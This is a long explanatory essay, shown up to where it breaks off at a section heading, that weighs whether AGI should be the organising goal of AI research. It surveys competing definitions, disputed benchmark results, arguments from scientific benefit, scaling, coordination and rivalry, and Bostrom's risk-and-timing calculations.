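# Should artificial general intelligence be the organising goal of AI research?

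## What AGI means and how it became a goal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers disagree about what would count as AGI, and some think the idea is too vague to use. Several of the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they are trying to build it. Their products are already general-purpose in a weaker sense, because people use one model for unrelated tasks such as drafting contracts, writing software and translating. Specialised systems handle one defined problem. The standard example is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. The dispute is over whether AGI should be the organising goal of AI research, meaning the aim by which a field or company decides what to fund, whom to hire and what to count as progress.

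A goal like AGI shapes research largely through ordinary decisions about resources. In 2026 OpenAI pulled back from Sora, its video generator, partly because Sora used a different line of technology from the company's main models. R&D World reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said two separate lines are hard to sustain when computing power is scarce. A company that mainly wanted to make good video software might have chosen differently.

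Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, spread the aim of AGI beyond the large companies. The ARC Prize is a contest based on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles the AI researcher François Chollet designed to measure progress towards general intelligence. In 2024 it drew 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams, and ARC Prize (2024) knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had shifted their priorities to work on it. The prevailing aim also shapes careers and publications. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the field neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, for decades partly because gatekeepers disfavoured unpopular research agendas.

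The goal of AGI influences fewer companies than the publicity suggests. Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* reports that the investment firm The Motley Fool found 29 companies using the language of AGI or superintelligence in US regulatory filings between January 2023 and October 2026. Of 515 large listed companies, 437 mentioned AI in their 2026 annual reports, but only Meta used AGI-related language in them. The goal of AGI guides a small number of developers and the people who fund and test their work, while most businesses adopt AI without reference to it.

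People who argue about AGI often do not distinguish what researchers should aim at from what companies should build or what governments should promote. Researchers need to know whether generality is a tractable scientific problem and whether anyone can measure progress on it. A company has to consider whether customers will pay for the product and whether it can control what it sells. Governments decide what to subsidise, purchase and forbid, and they act for people who neither build nor buy these systems. It is consistent to think that general intelligence is a good subject for a laboratory and that no company should yet deploy it. Authors usually write for one of these audiences. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues address the research community, whereas OpenAI wrote its charter to govern a company.

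### From Dartmouth to superintelligence

The ambition to build general intelligence is as old as AI research. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on what they called artificial intelligence. They started from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, which covered intelligence as a whole rather than particular tasks such as chess or translation.

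Companies later invested heavily in expert systems, narrower programs that apply hand-written rules within one area. When that bubble burst, the field entered one of its periodic slumps, or "AI winters". A small group of researchers kept pursuing the broader aim. One of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that colleagues considered anyone who talked of building real thinking machines "a nutcase". The group adopted the name AGI, which spread in the 2000s, and by 2020 it had held its thirteenth conference. Its members did not regard human ability as an end point. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point" and expected machines to pass it.

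DeepMind, founded in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, brought the goal of building AGI into industry. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and committed to ensuring that AGI would benefit all of humanity.

The term then acquired legal significance. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it rights to the company's technology, with an exception for AGI, so the two firms needed a way to decide when AGI had arrived. In December 2024 the news outlet The Information reported that they had agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could generate about 100 billion dollars in profit. Brockman told reporters in September 2026 that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes these remarks from The New Stack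 in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That may be right, but a mission can direct hiring and spending even without a contract.

The stated aim has moved past human-level AI to superintelligence, which usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a July 2025 earnings release that he was excited to build "personal superintelligence" for everyone. In December 2026 Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

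One proposed route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which then do the same. OpenAI now rates its models for early signs of this. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, was OpenAI's first public model to receive a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The rating concerns a model's ability to speed up the development of new AI, which is far short of a cycle that runs without people.

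This shift has made the older term, AGI, less clear. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious.

### Four kinds of definition

Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work people are paid to do. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" points to agents, AI systems that take a sequence of actions towards a goal with little supervision. A chatbot that needs a fresh instruction at every step would not qualify, however good its answers. "Most" work is less clear, since it could refer to occupations, hours or wages. If physical jobs such as nursing and building count, software without a capable robot cannot meet the definition.

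Microsoft and OpenAI's reported profit clause replaced these uncertainties with a sum that accountants could estimate. But profit depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as ability, and a company might reach the sum with several narrow products. Jensen Huang, who then led the chip company Nvidia, set a far lower economic bar earlier in 2026. He would count an agent as AGI if it created a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and by that standard AGI already existed. He put the chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at zero, R&D World reported.

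*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a graded definition. It separates the breadth of a system's capabilities from its level of performance, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes. Performance starts at "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. Morris and her colleagues placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at the emerging level of general AI, so on their scale a weak form of AGI was already in use. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in an essay that year that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things that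 nobody had directly trained them to do.

The higher levels are harder to apply because an evaluator needs a set of tasks that fairly represents most cognitive work, and scores from skilled adults on each task. Morris and her colleagues did not supply such a set.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took a cognitive approach in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). For them an AGI matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They borrowed their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from test results. It yields ten areas, each worth a tenth of the total:

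- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning on unfamiliar problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored a little under 60%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories. The method therefore gives a profile of strengths and gaps as well as a total. However, the equal weights are the authors' choice, and the list depends on what counts as intelligence, which has long been disputed. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who argue that vague definitions of AGI damage research, point out that psychologists have reached no consensus on the question.

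In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. He argued that skill at a given task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs his benchmarks, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

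Its tests use puzzles that are unfamiliar but easy for people. Two people tried the private tasks of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and then reach it. About 500 members of the public played the games before launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it.

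### GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI had arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and suggested that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. Siegler and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* both report these remarks. Earlier in the year Brockman had put himself at "70 to 80% there". On 6 September Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived", although he had earlier called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point" on an earnings call, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*. The AGI Society, the association behind the AGI conference, noted that neither man had given a definition, test or threshold.

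Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra received two scores. OpenAI advertised 99.9%, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports 62.7%. The scores came from different harnesses, the software around a model that determines what tools it can use and what it retains from one step to the next. The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The gap therefore has a lot to do with memory. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result without it.

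Critics first objected to OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, still a very large gain in about two months. The article also reports Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five published metrics after the launch. Some of the changes favoured a competitor, and OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. The changes are a reason for caution about OpenAI's own table, but they do not affect the two ARC-AGI-3 scores, which ARC Prize measured itself.

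Which score matters more depends on what counts as the "system". Customers can buy a model with a harness around it, so the higher score describes a real product. ARC Prize accepts this and now publishes both scores, but it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

The evidence that Astra learns efficiently is strong. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. The foundation still declined to call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the organisers had said when they launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. No score on these games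 can settle that objection, because the action counts cover only what happens inside a game. Chollet's definition also counts prior experience, so Astra passed the available test without meeting the learning-based definition of AGI.

Astra fares less well under the economic definition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments that take several steps, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI also lists as professional work. These results compare Astra with other models and do not show that it outperforms people at most paid work. They also leave out physical work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) adds that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of tasks from paid occupations, and treats whether Astra meets the charter's standard as an open question.

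Under the graded definition, Astra is clearly some kind of AGI, because far weaker models qualified as "emerging" AGI three years earlier. The remaining disagreement is over its level. Its score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, would on its own suggest a very high level. But the definition depends on performance across most tasks, and Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, so a uniform "expert" rating is hard to defend.

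Under the cognitive definition, Astra would probably score well above GPT-5 but below 100%. Its weak point is likely to be memory. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. This helps with the work but is more like a filing system than a person's lasting memory, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat such workarounds as a sign that the underlying ability is missing. Astra's recall is also unreliable. According to The Next Web, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that its hallucination rate on a knowledge benchmark had fallen from 92% but was still 51%.

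So depending on the definition, the same model is an AGI of disputed grade, a partial AGI, an unproven case or a near miss. Anyone who claims that AGI has or hasn't arrived has to choose one of these definitions first.

Newer models have not resolved the matter. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark meant to expose the gap between machines and people, stopped separating the best models within eight months. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that the leading models scored below 1% in the spring. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved its score with a provider adapter.

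A specialised system can evidently do very well on ARC-AGI-2, which is another reason not to equate high ARC scores with generality. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 91.25% on the private tasks, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries as purpose-built systems that run on strictly limited compute.

Experience with the new models is also mixed. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* takes AGI to mean "an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" done on a computer. It judges Fable 5.2 "almost" there, though the model falls well behind people in important areas. Zvi, in *AI #197*, found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

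By then the argument had moved from whether AGI had arrived to whether superintelligence had. On 20 November an Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpöge, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that two days later Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Musk was judging AI by the hardest problem it had helped to solve, while LeCun was comparing it with how quickly people learn an ordinary skill.

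## The case for making AGI the goal

People can support AGI as a goal without agreeing on what it is or whether it has arrived. Their five main arguments concern what a more general system would do for the world, and what would happen if careful developers declined to build one. Each argument depends on different facts, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

### Faster science and medicine

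*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, gives a detailed account of the benefits. Amodei, who prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how much it would speed up science. A laboratory may gain little from extra intelligence if something else limits its work, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei calls the benefit of adding more intelligence the marginal return to intelligence, and expects it to vary between fields.

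Amodei thinks that more intelligence would speed up biology considerably. He estimates that major discoveries, often new ways to measure or alter living systems, come about once a year and drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers tend to make them, which he takes as a sign of skill rather than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, so that biology would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He doubts that it could make a century's progress in one year, because cells take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

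OpenAI also predicted in November 2025 that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns of catastrophic risk amid exponential AI development*. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 holds up, mathematics has moved faster than OpenAI predicted. But mathematicians don't need cell cultures or patients, so their progress is weak evidence about medicine.

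Many biologists doubt that a lack of intelligence is what holds their field back. They say AI can analyse data but cannot produce more of it or make bad data good. Amodei replies that they are treating AI as a tool for analysis, whereas he means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods of measurement. He also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect their effects. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

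That is a good answer to the point about data analysis, but the evidence for a tenfold speed-up is weaker. The same researchers may keep succeeding because they run the best-funded laboratories, and missed opportunities are much easier to see afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, broadly favours moving quickly but expects systems just short of AGI to have little immediate effect on death rates. New treatments have to pass trials and then reach enough people.

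It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires AGI. Amodei offers AlphaFold as a proof of principle but concedes that it is a narrow tool. R&D World quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, calling AlphaFold 3 his favourite example of any AI and adding, "Maybe we don't need AGI right now." But on Amodei's account, a specialised system removes one obstacle, and people then have to find the next one and build something for it, whereas a general researcher could do both. The argument for AGI is therefore strongest where scientists do not yet know which problem they need to solve.

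### General methods and cheaper computing

The second argument comes from the history of AI research. Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, claimed that across 70 years of research, general methods that exploit computing power had proved the most effective "by a large margin". Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

Sutton's examples include chess, where the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Most computer chess researchers had worked on methods that used human understanding of the game, and Sutton recalls that they were not good losers. Matuschak's notes in *Rich Sutton* list Go, speech recognition and computer vision as further cases. They also record that Sutton thinks the field resists the lesson because researchers enjoy seeing their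 own understanding of a problem prove useful.

Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Most researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, which leaves building in human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake methods that rely on built-in knowledge.

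This is a strong argument about how to build AI systems, but it has a gap as an argument for making AGI the goal, because people can use a general method for a narrow purpose. The 1997 chess machine won by search and could only play chess. AlphaFold outperformed decades of carefully designed physics modelling, as Amodei points out, but its task was still to predict protein structure. Both cases fit Sutton's lesson, and neither required anyone to aim at general intelligence.

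Supporters of AGI can fill the gap by arguing that a general model lets many products share the same development work. OpenAI's Brockman told an interviewer that improving pre-training, the first large stage of training a model, makes every later step easier, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and learns from them faster. If so, one improvement to a general model benefits every product built on it, while a company with ten specialised systems would have to improve each one separately. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim about particular technologies, and Brockman has an obvious interest in it.

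The lesson may also hold only for some kinds of problem. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scaling has kept beating other approaches and asks which problems this applies to. Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, so a machine can generate as many practice games as needed. For speech and images, there are huge collections of recorded examples. A rare disease offers neither unlimited practice nor a large set of examples, so human knowledge may stay valuable for longer there.

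Marcus goes further and disputes that scaling will continue to work. In an October 2025 talk, he said that scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve with more data and computing power, are regularities like Moore's law, and that "Moore's Law ran out". He cited GPT-5 as a disappointment. The large gains of 2026 count against any suggestion that progress had stalled, but it is unclear from them how much of the progress came from scale alone. Sutton has since praised Marcus for his arguments about the limits of language models. Marcus presents this as a change of heart, but Sutton may not have changed his mind. In his essay, Sutton favours methods that make good use of computing power, and he could hold that view while doubting that language models are the best such method.

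### A common target for a scattered field

Few supporters of AGI set out the coordination argument at length, but some make parts of it when discussing other things. Amodei writes that people need "something to rally people to rise above their squabbles", since fear alone will not motivate them. Brockman wants "one AI layer" that a company can adapt to each application with little extra work. Together, these remarks suggest that an ambitious shared goal helps people who work on vision, language and robotics build on one another's results, and gives funders a reason to support work that no single application would justify.

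People can coordinate on a goal only if they agree on what would count as reaching it. The Moon landing was a clear goal because everyone would recognise a person standing on the Moon. AGI is less clear. A laboratory following OpenAI's economic definition would work on paid tasks, while one following Chollet's would work on learning from little experience, so the two might have little in common beyond the name of their goal.

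A defender can reply that the slogan is enough to start with, because people then choose more concrete targets to stand in for it, as start-ups did when they changed their plans to work on ARC-AGI. But then people are coordinating mostly around the benchmark, and a benchmark for medical reasoning or weather prediction could serve the same purpose in its own field. Benchmarks also stop being useful, as ARC-AGI-3 did within eight months of its release.

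Concentrating research on one approach is also risky. Marcus argues that the mind has parts that work in different ways, and he favours hybrid systems over a single method. If he is right, a field that has put nearly all its effort into one kind of model will discover its mistake late. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of deep learning, which the field neglected for decades, and this suggests that such a mistake can happen. The coordination argument is strongest inside one organisation, where managers have to divide a limited budget. For the field as a whole, it supports having some shared targets but gives little reason to make AGI the main one.

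A common goal can also turn the people who share it into competitors. That leads to the argument developers give most often when asked why they don't stop.

### Rivalry and the careful developer

According to the rivalry argument, somebody will build AGI, so it is better for careful developers to build it first, which they can do only by working on it themselves. In its charter, reproduced in *Mission culture values*, OpenAI held that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". In *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, OpenAI still considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but by then it was also asking for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

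A simple game shows why developers might build AGI even if they would all prefer that nobody did. Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to build it or hold back. Each assigns a score of 0 to a disaster that ruins both, 10 to coming second, and 100 to getting there first and safely. If both hold back, each scores 60, because slower progress still brings benefits. A developer that builds alone can take some care and runs a 20% risk of disaster. If both build, they take less care and the risk rises to 40%.

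A developer that builds alone can then expect 80% of 100, or 80, and the one that holds back can expect 80% of 10, or 8. If both build, each has an even chance of coming first, so the average prize is 55, which the 40% risk reduces to an expected 33 each.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 60, B 60 | A 8, B 80 |
| **A builds** | A 80, B 8 | A 33, B 33 |

If B holds back, A prefers to build, because 80 is more than 60. If B builds, A still prefers to build, because 33 is more than 8. B reasons the same way, so both build and each gets 33, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

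The result depends on how dangerous the developers think AGI is. If A put its own risk of disaster above 40%, building alone would be worth less than 60, and A would hold back as long as it expected B to. The developers most likely to break a pact are therefore those most confident in their own safety work. They may be wrong, in which case their mistake would harm the others.

Being able to verify a rival's restraint changes the game, though for a less obvious reason than it might seem. Simply knowing that B has held back gives A no reason to do the same, since that is when A gains most from building. Verification helps because each side can make its restraint conditional. A holds back while inspections find nothing, and starts building if they catch B. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors discover a secret project early enough for the race to restart on equal terms. A developer that cheats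 then expects

33*d* + 80(1 − *d*),

which is less than 60 once *d* is above about 43%. If inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, cheating is worth about 38 and both sides do better by keeping the agreement. If they catch one in five, cheating is worth about 71 and the agreement fails. Even good inspections don't create an agreement, however. If each developer is certain that the other will build, both still build.

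Bostrom describes how an arrangement of this kind could work in practice. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced as dangerous systems came within reach, the two sides might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. He also warns that some parties might cheat by moving work into covert programmes, which would lower *d* in the game if inspectors struggled to find them.

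Critics can point out that anyone can use the rivalry argument. Every developer may believe that it is the careful one, and each new entrant gives the others another reason to hurry. Predicting that somebody will build AGI then makes it more likely that somebody will. Public commitments to slow down have not obviously stopped this. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic continued to release advanced models after their leaders had called for a slower pace.

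Developers reply, fairly, that holding back alone would hand the lead to someone else (the 8 in the table). OpenAI says that when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, it did so "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. A leading developer can also use its lead to pause for safety. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the present leader is only a few months ahead, so the pause would be short.

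Developers increasingly accept that they cannot solve this alone. In November 2025 OpenAI called for "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics" (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). Jakub Pachocki, an OpenAI scientist, has since asked for common safety standards and closer cooperation with governments (Outlook Business, *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control calls for slowdowns*). In *Our principles*, OpenAI also expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI efforts before going further.

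The game supports them on this. While no agreement exists, a careful developer has a reason to stay near the front and an equally good reason to seek an agreement that others can verify. The game does not show that AGI is a good goal for the field, because both players would be better off if neither pursued it.

### The cost of delay

Bostrom's paper challenges the game's assumption that joint restraint is the best result for both sides. He argues that for people alive today, restraint may be worse than taking a considerable risk. Opponents of AGI often compare it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers the comparison with a patient who has a fatal heart condition and is considering dangerous surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, so people also die while AGI is delayed.

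The simplest version of his calculation compares two life expectancies. Let *p* be the chance that building superintelligence kills everyone, L₁ the years a person can expect to live if it goes well, and L₀ the years they can expect without it. Building increases life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × L₁ > L₀.

Bostrom sets L₀, the remaining life expectancy without AGI, at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the median age. For L₁, the life expectancy if AGI goes well, he supposes that medicine reduces everyone's annual risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and keeps it there. People would then live for 1,400 years on average. If *p*, the chance that AGI kills everyone, is 20%, building it gives an expected 1,120 years of life, compared with 40 without it. Building AGI gives more expected years until *p* reaches 97%.

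That number is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. The calculation also assumes that if humanity survives, the new medicine is certain to follow.

#### When waiting makes AGI safer

Bostrom next considers delaying AGI, which is usually an option. He supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year, while people continue to die at the usual rate. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year, waiting one year lowers it to 18%, which improves the chance of success by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and four in five of them would have lived to benefit from an immediate launch. That loss is also about two percentage points, so it nearly cancels the gain. Under these assumptions, Bostrom calculates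 that the optimal delay is 8.1 months.

His formula can be rearranged into a rule for when to stop waiting. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now, *m*₁ the rate after success, and *r* the rate at which risk declines.[^]

The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. A world that started at 50% would wait 9.4 years to reach that level before launching. Faster progress lowers the threshold, because each extra year of waiting reduces risk more. If risk fell by half every year, the threshold would be about 3%. If it fell by only 1% a year, the threshold would be 69%, since waiting would achieve little. Under this model, the acceptable risk is therefore highest when safety research is going badly, which is an uncomfortable result.

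#### When later years count for less

Many people care more about the next decade than about a decade several centuries away. Economists represent this with a discount rate, which reduces the value of each year according to how far off it is. At a rate of 3% a year, the best wait in the 20% example grows from 8.1 months to 2.6 years.

Discounting has a much larger effect on the original choice between now and never. At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 present years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. If a safe superintelligence also has only a one-in-ten chance of delivering the life extension, and lives otherwise stay as they are, the acceptable risk falls to about 7%. So the claim that even very high risks are worth taking depends on confidence that superintelligence would deliver the life extension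 and on giving great weight to distant years.

In Bostrom's 20% example, launching at once would be best if life after AGI were twice as good as life now, even with discounting. But most people would refuse to bet the life they have on an even chance of doubling it. When Bostrom adds that degree of caution, the best wait is 1.1 years.

#### When future generations count

Bostrom's analysis covers only people who are already alive, as its title indicates, and leaves the interests of future generations for other work. Including them changes the answer a great deal. Individual deaths during a delay are still losses, but humanity continues. If the future is long enough to outweigh everything else, the main risk of waiting is that something other than AI destroys humanity in the meantime.

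Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is now about 29 years, and the risk at launch is below 1%. If other dangers were ten times greater, the wait would be about eight years.

| Version of the 20% example | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today, no discounting | 8.1 months | 19% |
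| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 15% |
| Life after AGI also twice as good | None | 20% |
| With caution about risk as well | 1.1 years | 18% |
| Future generations dominate, other dangers at 0.1% a year | About 29 years | 0.9% |

Binder (2021) had earlier modelled the choice for humanity as a whole in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised how easily it could be rational to accept risks of a few percent. Binder also noted that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks. This is worrying when combined with the rivalry game, because the people who decide when to launch may use the selfish calculation.

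Readers who discussed *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online objected strongly to its leaving out future people. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the restricted view as the whole truth and wanted to examine one part of a complicated ethical question at a time. He added that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that people alive today do care what happens to humanity after them. The critic is right, and even a modest concern for the long future can outweigh the gains from moving a few months faster.

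#### Fast research and slow release

Bostrom's practical advice is more cautious than the 97% figure suggests. He separates the time it takes to develop AGI from any pause between having a working system and releasing it widely. Safety researchers could learn most at the start of that pause, when they can first test the real system and use its abilities in their own work. They would learn less as the pause went on. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

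This distinction is the paper's most useful one for deciding what researchers should aim at. It supports AGI as a research goal much more clearly than it supports early release. But it also requires a developer to hold back a finished system when rivals are closest and the reward for releasing it is greatest. Bostrom recognises that a badly designed pause could push work into secret or military programmes, and says his analysis does not by itself recommend any policy.

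Medical progress could also change the calculation. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without AGI, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI, because most people alive today could still expect to see it. He allows that less general AI might produce such a breakthrough. If it did, the case for hurrying towards AGI would be weaker.

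### Consent

Even if the calculation clearly favoured building AGI, it would not settle who may decide to build it. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but one participant in the online discussion complained that Bostrom's surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences and leaves the timing to a "utilitarian social planner". Bostrom answered that people can analyse the consequences of a choice without deciding who ought to make it, and that the real decision will probably not come from an ideally legitimate process. This is a reasonable defence of the analysis, but it does not entitle any developer to act on it.

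The problem is worse because people's interests differ. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch than young, comfortable people. Suppose AGI would add 20 years to everyone's life but might kill everyone instead. Someone with ten years left would gain from building it at any risk below 67%, while someone with 60 years left should refuse any risk above 25%. If the risk were 40%, the second person would have good reason to refuse but could not opt out of the launch the way a patient can turn down an operation.

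Giving extra weight to the worst-off, as Bostrom considers doing, would favour an earlier date, but it would still mean weighing people's interests without asking them. Supporters of speed can fairly answer that nobody has asked the dying whether they agree to wait, so delay lacks universal consent too. That is a reason to make the choice through public institutions that can hear both groups, rather than leave it to whichever company builds AGI first. OpenAI now describes how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence as a question "that society must answer".

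## The case for many specific goals instead

Some researchers doubt that AI research needs a single shared goal. At the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors argued that the field should pursue many goals, each specific enough for other people to judge, and that talk of AGI gets in the way. They don't define AGI, because the disagreement over its meaning is part of their argument.

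The authors work at universities, research organisations and companies, including Google, and some object to AGI more strongly than others. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2025) that he was surprised by how thoughtful many accounts of AGI were. The group wrote for other researchers, whom they consider especially responsible for separating hype from reality. They describe six obstacles to choosing good goals, which they call "traps".

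### Vague words and weak experiments

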